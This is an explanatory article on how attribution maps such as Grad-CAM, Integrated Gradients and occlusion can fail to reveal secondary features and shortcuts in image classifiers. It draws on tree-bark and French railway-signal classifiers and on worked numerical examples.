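# Secondary features that attribution maps can hide in image classifiers

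## What an attribution map says about an image classifier

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image by its influence on the output of an image classifier, a neural network that assigns images to a fixed set of classes. It usually appears as a colour overlay on the image, with red marking the greatest influence, and is also called a heat map or saliency map. Researchers use these maps to find out why a classifier gave a particular answer, and often to check whether it relies on the object in the picture or on something that tends to appear alongside it.

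*BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) relied on this kind of check for a small network trained to recognise 20 tree species in Bangladesh from smartphone photographs of bark. The network reached about 96.6% accuracy on test photographs. However, the photographs came from only four districts, some species grew in only some of those districts, and nobody cropped the images, so the network could have identified a species from the sand, foliage or sky around the trunk. To test for this, the team used Grad-CAM to draw an attribution map for one correctly classified photograph of each species. The maps were strongest on the trunk, except for the royal palm's, which was almost uniform. The team concluded that the model "has not learned the site shortcut".

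On 200 test images, the team blanked out pixels from the highest-ranked on the map to the lowest and tracked the classifier's confidence. If the ranking puts the important pixels first, confidence falls quickly, so a lower score is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.298, against 0.342 for a random ranking. In the reverse test, which adds pixels back and where a higher score is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.476, against 0.354 for a random ranking. The team also replaced the weights in the last parts of the network with random numbers. The maps collapsed, which shows that they depend on what the network learned.

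These results support only the limited claim that the regions Grad-CAM marks matter more to this classifier than regions picked at random. Ali and colleagues call the separation modest, and the deletion score had a spread of 0.154, more than three times the gap between Grad-CAM and chance. None of the checks changes the background while leaving the trunk alone, so they don't show whether the classifier also relies on the background. The test accuracy doesn't show this either. Each tree supplied 10 to 40 photographs, and the paper acknowledges that photographs of the same trunk appear in both the training and test data. A background that the network memorised in training would therefore still help it in the test.

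### From image to class score

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes them through a series of layers. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) explains that each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, the type used in most early work on attribution maps, a layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, and the activations from one filter form a grid called a feature map. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later layers respond to larger patterns such as dogs' faces.

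The last internal layer is the penultimate layer. If its activations are $h_1, \dots, h_K$, the network computes a number for each class $c$ by a weighted sum:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, h_k + b_c$$

This number is the class score, or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The margin is the predicted class's score minus a competing class's score, and it determines the ratio between their probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred to work with scores because a fall in the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability.

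The class score is a sum, so several visual patterns can contribute to it at once. Researchers describe these patterns as concepts, where a concept is a direction in the network's internal activations that responds to a recognisable visual pattern. The direction can be a single feature map or, more generally, a combination of many units. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found a feature map that responded to grass in the background of photographs whose subjects had little in common. A secondary concept is one that contributes substantially to a class's score but does not rank first for that class.

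Some of the patterns a network learns are shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A single feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images for each class. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Their maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the cause was the training set, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

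In that case the shortcut was prominent enough to show up on the map, and the team could confirm it by changing the data. The bark study instead infers that the model has no shortcut because none is visible on the map. How reliable that inference is depends on how the map was computed.

### Six ways to compute a map

**Gradient.** The oldest of the gradient methods asks how much the class score would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel value $x_i$ and plot its size:

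$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, the map shows the largest of each pixel's three values. A single backward pass through the network yields the whole map. Taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The derivative also measures sensitivity, not contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, one returning 1.05 dollars per dollar and the other 10. The second has the larger derivative, but if someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 of the final 115,000.

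**Gradient times input.** Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value moves the number closer to a contribution:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, explain this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be badly wrong for a network, because the slope at the image may differ from the slope between zero and the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so both methods so far assign the input an attribution of zero, even though it alone produced the output.

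Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a neutral starting image $x'$, called the baseline and usually black, to the real image $x$.

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the tiny example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average derivative, one half, by the distance, 2, gives the input an attribution of 1, which is the entire change in output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

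**Grad-CAM.** The method in the bark study works on feature maps instead of pixels, typically those of the last convolutional layer. For each feature map $A^k$ it averages the derivative of the class score over all $Z$ positions, which gives the map a weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and discards whatever is negative:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

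A current textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), presents Grad-CAM as a way around the noise of pixel-level maps, because it uses late feature maps, which are coarser but carry more information about the class. The bark maps have 7 × 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels across. Grad-CAM also covers only what passes through the chosen layer. BarkNet-Lite has a separate colour branch, which joins the texture branch for the last time after the layer Ali and colleagues used for their maps. Their maps therefore cannot show colour evidence that enters at that junction, whether it comes from bark or background.

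**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus took a more direct route. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The attribution of a patch $p$ is the drop that covering it causes:

$$R_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to the text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strong activation need not have a strong effect on the answer. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image with a square, measures that effect directly but is slow. Ancona and colleagues show that the map also depends on the size of the square. In their example, only the larger squares produced a map focused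 on the main subject.

**Random masking.** Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once. Their method generates $N$ random masks $M_n$, multiplies the image $I$ by each, and runs the classifier $f$ on the results. A pixel's importance is the average confidence over the masks that leave it visible:

$$R(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

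Here $\lambda$ is the pixel's position and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Hiding pixels one by one could disturb the network in unnatural ways, so the method makes each mask from a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, which it enlarges smoothly and shifts at random. The method needs no access to the network's interior, but it has to run the network thousands of times per image (8,000 for one of the networks tested).

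### Which attributions add up

Integrated Gradients attributions sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates that other paths from baseline to image preserve this property. None of the other five methods has it in general, though gradient times input has it for linear models. Occlusion gives the true effect of covering each patch by itself, but these effects need not sum to the effect of covering all the patches, because one patch may make another redundant. Grad-CAM comes close to completeness in networks that average the last feature maps and compute the class scores directly from the averages. In these networks, the weighted feature maps summed over all positions equal the class score minus its constant term,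 but the ReLU then removes the negative part.

The attributions in a complete map add up to the whole score, but completeness doesn't determine how the score is divided among the inputs. A complete map can therefore give no credit to an input that matters. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs outputs 1 when the inputs are 1 and 3. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first, even though setting either one to zero would bring the output to zero. The Shapley–Shubik method, a rule from economics that is also complete, gives each input half.

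Ancona and colleagues proved a broader limit for the methods they compared, which included gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one-pixel occlusion. Unless the model behaves linearly, none of these methods can produce attributions that add up, for every group of pixels of any size, to the effect of removing that group, because a single number per pixel cannot record how pixels act together.

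### Deletion and insertion tests

Attribution methods can disagree about the same image, so researchers need a way to tell which map is closer to what the network computes. They can compare maps with outlines that people have drawn around the object, but Petsiuk and colleagues object that this measures agreement with people. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a map that correctly marks the road would score lower.

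"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" proposed two tests of attribution maps that use only the classifier. The deletion test sets pixels to zero a few at a time, most important first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a widely used network, the paper's random-masking method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

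Both tests feed the network images unlike any it saw in training, so Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop simply because the altered image is unfamiliar. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in more relevant secondary information. Ancona and colleagues saw a related split on an image of a handwritten zero, where removing pixels in the order given by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but the order given by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect after about 20 pixels.

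The deletion test is poor at detecting features that a map omits. Once removing the top-ranked pixels has pushed the probability close to zero, the order of the remaining pixels hardly affects the area under the probability curve. A map can therefore score well while ranking a useful patch of background no higher than empty sky. The insertion test is somewhat more sensitive to such a patch, but only if the patch still raises the probability after the main object has reappeared.

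The inference in the bark study is also much older than the study. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus asked whether a classifier locates the object or only uses the surrounding context. When they covered the object, the class probability dropped sharply, and they took this as clear evidence that the classifier locates the object. The drop shows that the object matters, but the surroundings could matter too, since a class score can draw on both. Likewise, a map centred on the object may not rule out other influences on the decision.

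## The railway-signal classifier where secondary concepts were noticed

In Fel's work with a classifier of French railway signals, the attribution maps looked right for most signal colours, but an analysis of the network's internal activations found additional concepts that contributed to the same class scores. Fel named them support concepts and conjectured that attribution maps can hide them.

According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), railway engineers already apply methods for explaining single predictions to production-grade software that detects and recognises trackside signals. They also use explanations to look for root causes after incidents. An explanation that leaves out part of the evidence could mislead them in either task.

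### The images and the network

*FRSign* (Harb, Rébéna and colleagues, 2020) presents 105,352 hand-labelled images of French railway signals. Two cameras in the driver's cab recorded them on a train that ran twice a month between Villeneuve-Saint-Georges and Montereau, near Paris. The images come from 393 video sequences, each showing one signal panel in one state, with an average of about 268 images per sequence. Images within a sequence closely resemble each other, so the dataset has far fewer distinct scenes than images. Fel reports that the longest sequence has about 5,200 images, or roughly 5% of the dataset.

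Red and violet signals mean stop, yellow means the next signal is red, and green means go. On panels with vertical columns of lamps, a white light concerns manoeuvres. The dataset also includes two types of horizontal panel, which show only white lights and indicate directions by the number of lamps lit. Misreading a signal can be dangerous because trains stop slowly. Harb and colleagues give the example of a ten-car passenger train, which needs about 500 metres to stop from 100 km/h.

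Fel trained three networks to sort cropped images of the signals into six classes, mainly to compare explanation methods on them. A ResNet-50 was the most accurate on test images at 92%, followed by a vision transformer at 90% and a VGG-16 at 85%. The crops contain little scenery, so any shortcut would more likely involve the signal's housing, the strip of background around it, or the cropping itself.

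The split between training and test data was stricter than in the bark study, where photographs of the same trunk appeared in both sets. Fel kept each video sequence entirely in one set, which prevents near-identical frames from inflating the test accuracy, and tried to balance the classes and panel types across the two sets. However, the train passed the same signals month after month, so different sequences of the same panel could still end up in both sets. Both sets also come from the same line and the same cameras. The 92% is therefore weak evidence of how the network would perform elsewhere. Harb and colleagues say the dataset still needs images from bad weather and from railways in the rest of the country, as well as a better balance of panel types and states.

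### Maps that looked right, and maps that did not

Fel first compared seven attribution methods using the insertion and deletion tests on 100 randomly chosen test images. The three that scored best were the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, SmoothGrad, and a method Fel had helped develop. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The third method masks regions in many combinations and uses Sobol indices, a statistical tool, to estimate how much of the variation in the output each region accounts for.

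For correctly classified red, yellow and violet signals, the maps were strongest on the lit lamps. Fel wrote that this could increase confidence in the model's decisions for these signals. Fel also noted that several methods might all score well while highlighting different areas, and that there could then be more than one way to explain the model's reasoning. A single map would give only one of these explanations.

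The misclassified images did not point to a shortcut either. Some were mislabelled. Others were labelled correctly, but stray light or a recording fault had hidden the signal's true colour, and a person would tend to classify them as the network did.

For white signals, however, the maps often highlighted areas away from the lamps, even when the network classified the signals correctly, and the location of these areas varied between images. Fel then used feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an artificial image to make a chosen class score as high as possible. The images for red, yellow and violet made sense. Those for white were still hard to interpret, although one suggested that the network might be responding to the contour of the light.

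### The border concept for white signals

Fel then applied CRAFT, a method that breaks a layer's activations into concepts and ranks them by their importance for a class. For red and orange signals, the top concepts were on the lights, as the maps had suggested. For white signals, the top concept appeared to be a "shear effect" at the borders of the image.

This only loosely matches the earlier hypothesis that the network uses the frame, though Fel presents it as confirmation. The feature visualisation had suggested that the network uses the contour of the light, whereas the concept concerns the edge of the picture, and a network could use either without the other.

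Fel does not establish what causes the effect, but suggests that biases in the dataset may be involved and that more varied images are needed. One possible cause is the shape of the panels. Horizontal panels show only white lights, and their crops are wide, while crops of vertical panels are tall. The ResNet-50 takes square images. If the crops were stretched or padded to fit, the edges of many white-signal images would look different from the edges of the others, and the network could learn to use the difference. The border would then be a shortcut, since it would stop predicting the colour if the cropping changed. A simple test would be to crop the same photographs in several ways and check whether the score for white changes.

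Whatever its cause, the border concept is not a hidden secondary concept, because it ranked first for its class and the maps for that class looked wrong. An auditor could not tell from those maps what the network was using, but would have had a reason to look further. Fel's conjecture is about the other classes, where the maps did not look wrong.

### The support-concept conjecture

After examining the white signals, Fel looked at lower-ranked concepts in other classes. The thesis shows four examples of secondary concepts, one each for the orange, red, yellow and violet class scores. It is unclear which signal "orange" refers to, because the dataset's list of signal states has no orange light. Fel conjectures that attribution maps may overlook several such features because they highlight the most important areas. These features could be shortcuts, "'hidden' by the attribution maps but still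 present internally".

This combines several claims, and there is little evidence for any of them. For example, Fel states that part of each class score depends on the concept shown but gives no figures, so a reader can't tell whether a concept supplies 30% of the score or 3%. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) shows that such figures can be produced. It divides one baseball-field photograph's class score of 19.7 among the concepts found in the image, leaving only 0.28 unexplained, and prints each concept's contribution next to a map of where it acts. A similar breakdown for a few signals would show how much less the second and third concepts contribute than the first.

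Even a large contribution might have little effect on the decision. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) examined what makes a network choose one class over another, and separated each concept's support for the chosen class from its suppression of the rival. Several important concepts strongly raised the scores for both beagle and English foxhound, which the network often confuses, so much of their effect on the margin cancelled out. Similarly, a concept that responds to the dark housing around a signal's lamps might add a lot to the scores for red, yellow and violet alike, and so do little to decide between them.

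To show that a map hides a concept, one would have to locate the concept in an image and compare its location with the map of that image. Fel doesn't report this comparison for the four examples. The concept might lie in an area that the map leaves blank. Or it might lie on the lamp with the top concept, in which case the map would colour the right pixels, but nobody could tell from it that the classifier was using two different patterns there. Either case would be a problem for an auditor, but a better map of the same kind would solve only the first.

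It is also uncertain whether the four concepts are shortcuts. A secondary concept, such as a lamp's position on a French signal, can be good evidence. On the five-lamp panel that Harb and colleagues describe, a single lit lamp is yellow in the first position, red in the second, green in the third, white in the fourth and violet in the fifth. A network could reasonably use position as well as colour, for instance when glare washes out the colour. But on the three-lamp panel, the lamp in the first position may be violet, red or yellow, so a network that learned the five-lamp rule and applied it here would be relying on a shortcut.

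The thesis is inconsistent about how much it has established. Fel first writes that "we can conjecture" that maps overlook such features, and proposes studying support concepts in future work. But the same section concludes that the analysis "confirms" that support concepts "play a critical role in achieving high performance levels", and that this affirms how pervasive biases and shortcuts are. Nothing in between justifies the stronger wording. The section reports no ablation, which would be needed to show that a concept is critical to performance. In an ablation, researchers remove the concept from the activations and measure how many more images the network gets wrong. The earlier wording is accurate. The railway case is a good reason to look for secondary concepts, but it doesn't show that these four mattered to the network's decisions or that the maps hid them.

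### Support features

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) proposes an idea with a similar name and offers some experimental support for it. Fel and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They decomposed the activations of the penultimate layer, which has 2,048 channels, into a dictionary of 10,000 features, or ten per class. When they replaced the original activations with versions rebuilt from the dictionary, more than 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same.

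The team wanted to know how complex each feature was, meaning how much of the network's computation was needed before the feature became available. For each of the $n$ layers they examined, they measured how well a linear formula could predict the feature's final value $z$ from that layer's activations $f_\ell(x)$. The complexity score is one minus the average:

$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_V\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big)$$

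Here $I_V$ is the share of the feature's variation that the linear formula predicts, multiplied by the feature's variance, which is usually around one. A feature that can be read from the early layers scores near 0, and one that emerges only at the end scores near 1. Simple features included sky, grass, blurred backgrounds and watermarks, while complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs.

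The team also measured each feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to the class score, whether positive or negative. By the end of training, complex features tended to be less important than simple ones. To explain why the network still had so many complex features, the team proposed the "Feature Support Theory", which holds that many features have little importance individually but play a significant role collectively. A thousand features that each add 0.01 to a class score would together add 10, more than half of the 19.7 in the baseball example.

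To test this, Fel and colleagues progressively removed the most complex features and found that the network's performance fell. The paper plots the decline but describes the impact in the text only as noticeable. Even so, the experiment shows that the network uses complex features, and the railway case has no comparable intervention.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the network depends on many *unimportant* features. The team removed features in order of complexity, but complex features only tend to be less important, so a few important ones among those removed could account for much of the decline. Removing features from least to most important would test the theory more directly.

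The paper measures a feature's importance as an average over images, so a rare feature gets a low value even if it is decisive when it does appear. If a feature adds 5 to the score of one image in a thousand and nothing to the rest, its average contribution is 0.005. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that common features rank higher for this reason. They also compare their result with earlier findings that pruning seemingly unimportant parts of a network can reduce its accuracy on rare items. So the decline may partly come from features that each have a large effect in a few images, rather than from many weak features acting together.

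Support concepts and support features are easy to confuse, but they lead to different predictions. A support concept contributes substantially to a class score by itself, so removing it should visibly lower the score. If it corresponds to a particular part of the image, a good enough map should be able to show it. Support features are individually negligible, so removing one should change almost nothing, and a map would have no distinct region to mark for it. An auditor could look for support concepts by examining a short list for each class, but would have to test support features in large groups.

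The two works also disagree about whether the extra features help the network. Fel worries that support concepts are shortcuts. In the complexity paper, support features help the network generalise and make it more robust. However, the paper also finds that complex features are individually more sensitive to image noise than simple ones.

### Related experiments from 2026

Two more recent studies bear on these ideas, although neither was designed to test them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a classifier of aircraft photographs using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active concepts from a large dictionary. The researchers selected eight concepts and suppressed them one at a time. Suppressing a concept only at the location where it was most active lowered the margin by 0.007 on average. Suppressing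 it across the whole image lowered the margin by 0.113, compared with 0.001 when they suppressed random concepts. Changing the image itself had much larger effects. The researchers conclude that the evidence inside the classifier is spread across multiple concepts and locations.

This result fits the first half of the support-features hypothesis, that single features matter little. It leaves open the second half, that they matter a great deal together, because the reported tests suppressed concepts one at a time. Even a support concept that researchers have singled out as interesting may barely affect the decision, so a picture of the concept cannot replace measuring its effect.

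The other study, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), shows that the choice of sparse autoencoder can affect whether evidence looks spread out or concentrated, even when the features describe the same kind of information. Researchers trained several sparse autoencoders on the activations of a video model, fitted a linear classifier to the features from each, and then removed the features that the classifier weighted most heavily. The evidence looked spread out with a standard autoencoder, where removing the top 50 features lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%. It looked concentrated with an autoencoder trained to keep its features steady from frame to frame, where removing just the top 10 lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%.

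Fel and colleagues note the related limitation that a dictionary built another way might contain concepts with different properties. This applies to the railway classifier too, because a concept is secondary only relative to the others in its dictionary. If one dictionary has a single concept for a red lamp and another splits it into the bright centre and the glow around it, a concept for the signal's housing might rank second to the single lamp concept but ahead of both narrower ones, even though the network and its decisions are the same.

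## How an attribution map can lose a feature that matters

Fel's conjecture is about features that go unseen because a map highlights the most important pixels, but a map can lose a feature in several other ways. Some features are lost when a method calculates the attributions, and others when people draw or read the map. These problems affect different methods, and fixing one may not help with another.

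### Spread

Evidence that covers a large area can add up to a lot even though each pixel's share is tiny. Suppose a classifier gives an image of 224 × 224 pixels a class score of 10, compared with zero for the baseline. A complete method, such as Integrated Gradients, might divide the score like this (the figures are invented):

| Part of the image | Pixels | Attribution per pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
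| Lamp | 500 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| Background | 20,000 | 0.0002 | 4.0 |
| Everything else | 29,676 | about 0.00003 | 1.0 |

The background supplies 40% of the score, almost as much as the lamp, but each lamp pixel has 50 times the attribution of a background pixel. On a map scaled to its brightest pixel, the background appears at 2% of peak brightness, which is hard to tell from black. A map of the top 1% of pixels, about 502 of them, shows the whole lamp but only two background pixels.

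If the contributions are additive and a competing class scores 7, removing the background changes the classifier's answer, because the predicted class's score falls from 10 to 6.

Coarser maps have the same problem. In a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map, each cell corresponds to 1,024 pixels. If the map divided the score in the same way, a cell of pure background would get about 0.2 and a cell containing the whole lamp about 5.1, so the background would appear at only 4% of the peak. Occlusion with a square of that size would give the same ratio. Random masking hides many patches at once, but it averages the results separately for each position, so the value at a background position reflects little more than the effect of its own patch.

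Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, measured how much of the attribution real maps show. In their main example, a photograph of a fireboat, a plain map highlighted the water jets on the left but not those on the right or the boat itself. The map showed roughly the 500 highest-ranked pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. The team then examined 63 images of about a million pixels each, using Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and another gradient-based method, and found that a map would need to show about 150,000 pixels to cover 80% of the attribution.

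These measurements show that plain maps can leave out most of the attribution, but not how often the missing part contains a separate feature. Some of the missing part may be noise or, like the jets on the right of the fireboat, more of a feature that the map already shows.

### Display choices

The same attributions can produce very different pictures, depending on how they are converted to brightness. In the fireboat example, the brightest pixel had about 25 times the attribution of the faintest pixel needed to cover 75% of the total. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, that faintest pixel would have a level of about 10, which looks black. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore clipped the attributions at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 1% of pixels the same maximum brightness. This raised the faintest pixel to about 50, which is visible, but hid any differences among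 the top 1%. Without clipping, a few extreme values can dominate, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a map may then show little more than a single pixel.

But clipping doesn't reliably reveal a secondary feature. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a common recipe, which takes absolute values, adds up the three colour channels, caps the result at the 99th percentile and scales it to between 0 and 1. In the lamp example, the lamp's 500 pixels make up just under 1% of the image, so the 99th percentile falls on a background pixel. The recipe would lower every lamp pixel to 0.0002 and draw the background as brightly as the lamp. If the lamp covered 510 pixels, the cap would fall on a lamp pixel and the background would return to 2% brightness. Attributions vary more smoothly in a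 real image, so the change would be less abrupt, but a secondary feature's visibility would still depend on how much of the image the main feature covers.

Some display rules also remove low values. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets everything below the 80th percentile to the bottom of the scale. At most 20% of the pixels, about 10,000 in the lamp example, can stay above this threshold. The rule would therefore erase more than half of the background, however much the background contributes in total.

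Scaling each map to its own maximum also makes a map of weak evidence look as intense as a map of strong evidence. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) draws a single explanation with four different scalings and recommends one common scale for a whole set of maps from the same method. In *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu, 2026), five methods produced visibly different maps for the same microscope images of mineral grains. Each map had its own scale, so the brightness of patches could not be compared between maps. Deletion tests on 30 grains could not distinguish any of the five methods from a random ranking. The sample was too small to show that the methods were no better than random, but the result gives no reason to assume that the bright patches were the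 influential ones.

A map can also lose features that count against a class. Grad-CAM discards negative values when it calculates a map, and people often leave them out when they draw other maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps both as absolute values, which keep the negative features but make them look the same as positive ones, and with different colours for positive and negative values. For the fireboat, negative pixels always appeared alongside positive ones and added little information, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that an entire feature can sometimes count against a class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first.

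Even a map that shows both positive and negative contributions can miss a feature that works only by lowering a competing class's score. If the background lowered the competitor's score by 4 points and added nothing to the predicted class's score, it would raise the margin between them by 4 but would not appear on the predicted class's map. A map of the difference between the two scores would show it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used such differences to decide which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 or a 6.

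People may prefer a map that shows less. Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare plain and clipped maps of 87 images for a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The doctors preferred the plain maps by about two to one, although these more often missed important features. The clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. But the doctors were judging what was relevant to a diagnosis, not what influenced the network. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the outline of the image, which is not a sign of disease. The team suggests that certain types of case may have come mostly from certain makes of camera, so the network could have learned to use the notch. An auditor looking for shortcuts would want to see the notch, even though a doctor could reasonably call it irrelevant.

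### Overlap

An attribution map has only one number for each location, even when the network uses several features there. If a lamp's colour adds 3 to the class score and its shape adds 2, the map shows a total of 5 on the lamp. With $R_{pk}$ as the contribution of concept $k$ at pixel $p$, the map shows only the sum:

$$R_p = \sum_k R_{pk}$$

The contributions of two features can also cancel. If a lamp's colour adds 0.01 at a pixel and its shape subtracts 0.01, the map is blank there even though both affect the score. Occlusion can't separate them either, since covering the lamp removes both.

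*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates people's ages. For three faces of different ages, the attribution maps all highlighted the area around the eyes. The paper's concept analysis suggested that the network had used large irises for the child, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for the young adult, and wrinkles for the oldest person.

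Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units in each layer until it reaches the pixels. To isolate a concept, they pass the score back through only one channel of an intermediate layer. This produces a map for that channel, and the map's values add up to the channel's contribution.

In a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a type of woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but could not show whether colour or shape mattered there. The separate maps showed that the most relevant concept was a dotted texture, mostly on the bird's body. A channel that responded to red spots on the head also contributed in the tail feathers. An auditor who looked only at the brightest part of the ordinary map would have missed the largest contribution.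 The dotted texture may have stood out less partly because its contribution was spread over plumage that covers much more of the bird than the eye does.

Splitting a map in this way can preserve the total. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes joint explanations in which the contributions over all pixels and concepts add up, at least approximately, to the network's output. The meaning of each concept is less certain, because Achtibat and colleagues chose names such as "red spot" by looking at example images, and a single channel may respond to several unrelated patterns.

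### Redundancy

Two features can each be enough to produce the same output. Suppose a network detects a red signal from the lamp's colour, $a$, and its position on the panel, $b$, and its output is

$$y = \min(1,\ a + b)$$

When both features are present, $a = b = 1$ and the output is 1. Their sum is 2, well above the level of 1 at which the output stops rising, so a slight change to either feature has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so is gradient times input. Removing the colour leaves $\min(1,\ 0 + 1) = 1$, so occlusion also gives the colour a score of zero, and likewise the position. But removing both features reduces the output to 0.

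Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline where both features are zero and increasing them together. The output rises during the first half of the path and then stays flat, so the attribution of the colour is

$$R_a = \int_0^{0.5} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The position also gets 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the output.

Random masking can detect the redundancy too, because it sometimes hides both features. If each is visible half the time, independently of the other, the average output is 1 when the colour is visible and 0.75 when an irrelevant part of the image is visible. But the difference shrinks as redundant features are added. If any one of ten features were enough, each feature would score 1 and an irrelevant part 0.999. Grad-CAM relies on gradients, so it misses the features if the output levels off after the layer it uses.

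Shrikumar and colleagues used the same two-input function to explain why they developed DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input, so it can credit a feature even where the gradient is zero. In their experiments on handwritten digits, however, Integrated Gradients performed about as well as gradient times input. They took this as a sign that the problem is uncommon for such images.

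In one task from a simulation with DNA sequences, a network had to detect whether a sequence contained both of two short patterns. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the basic version of DeepLIFT sometimes gave one of the patterns no credit, even though the network needed both. A version of DeepLIFT that treated positive and negative contributions separately largely corrected this. Neither experiment used photographs, so they don't show how often either problem affects ordinary image classifiers.

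Explaining the probability instead of the class score can make a useful feature look redundant. Suppose the lamp image scores 10 for the predicted class and 3 for the only other class, which gives the predicted class a probability of 99.9%. If covering the background lowers the predicted class's score by 4 points, its probability only falls to 95.3%. An occlusion map based on probabilities would show a drop of less than 5 percentage points, even though the background supplied 40% of the score.

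A shortcut can stay hidden when it is redundant with another feature. If colour and position always agree in the training data, removing either one has little effect, and the network's reliance on position may only show up on a panel where the two disagree.

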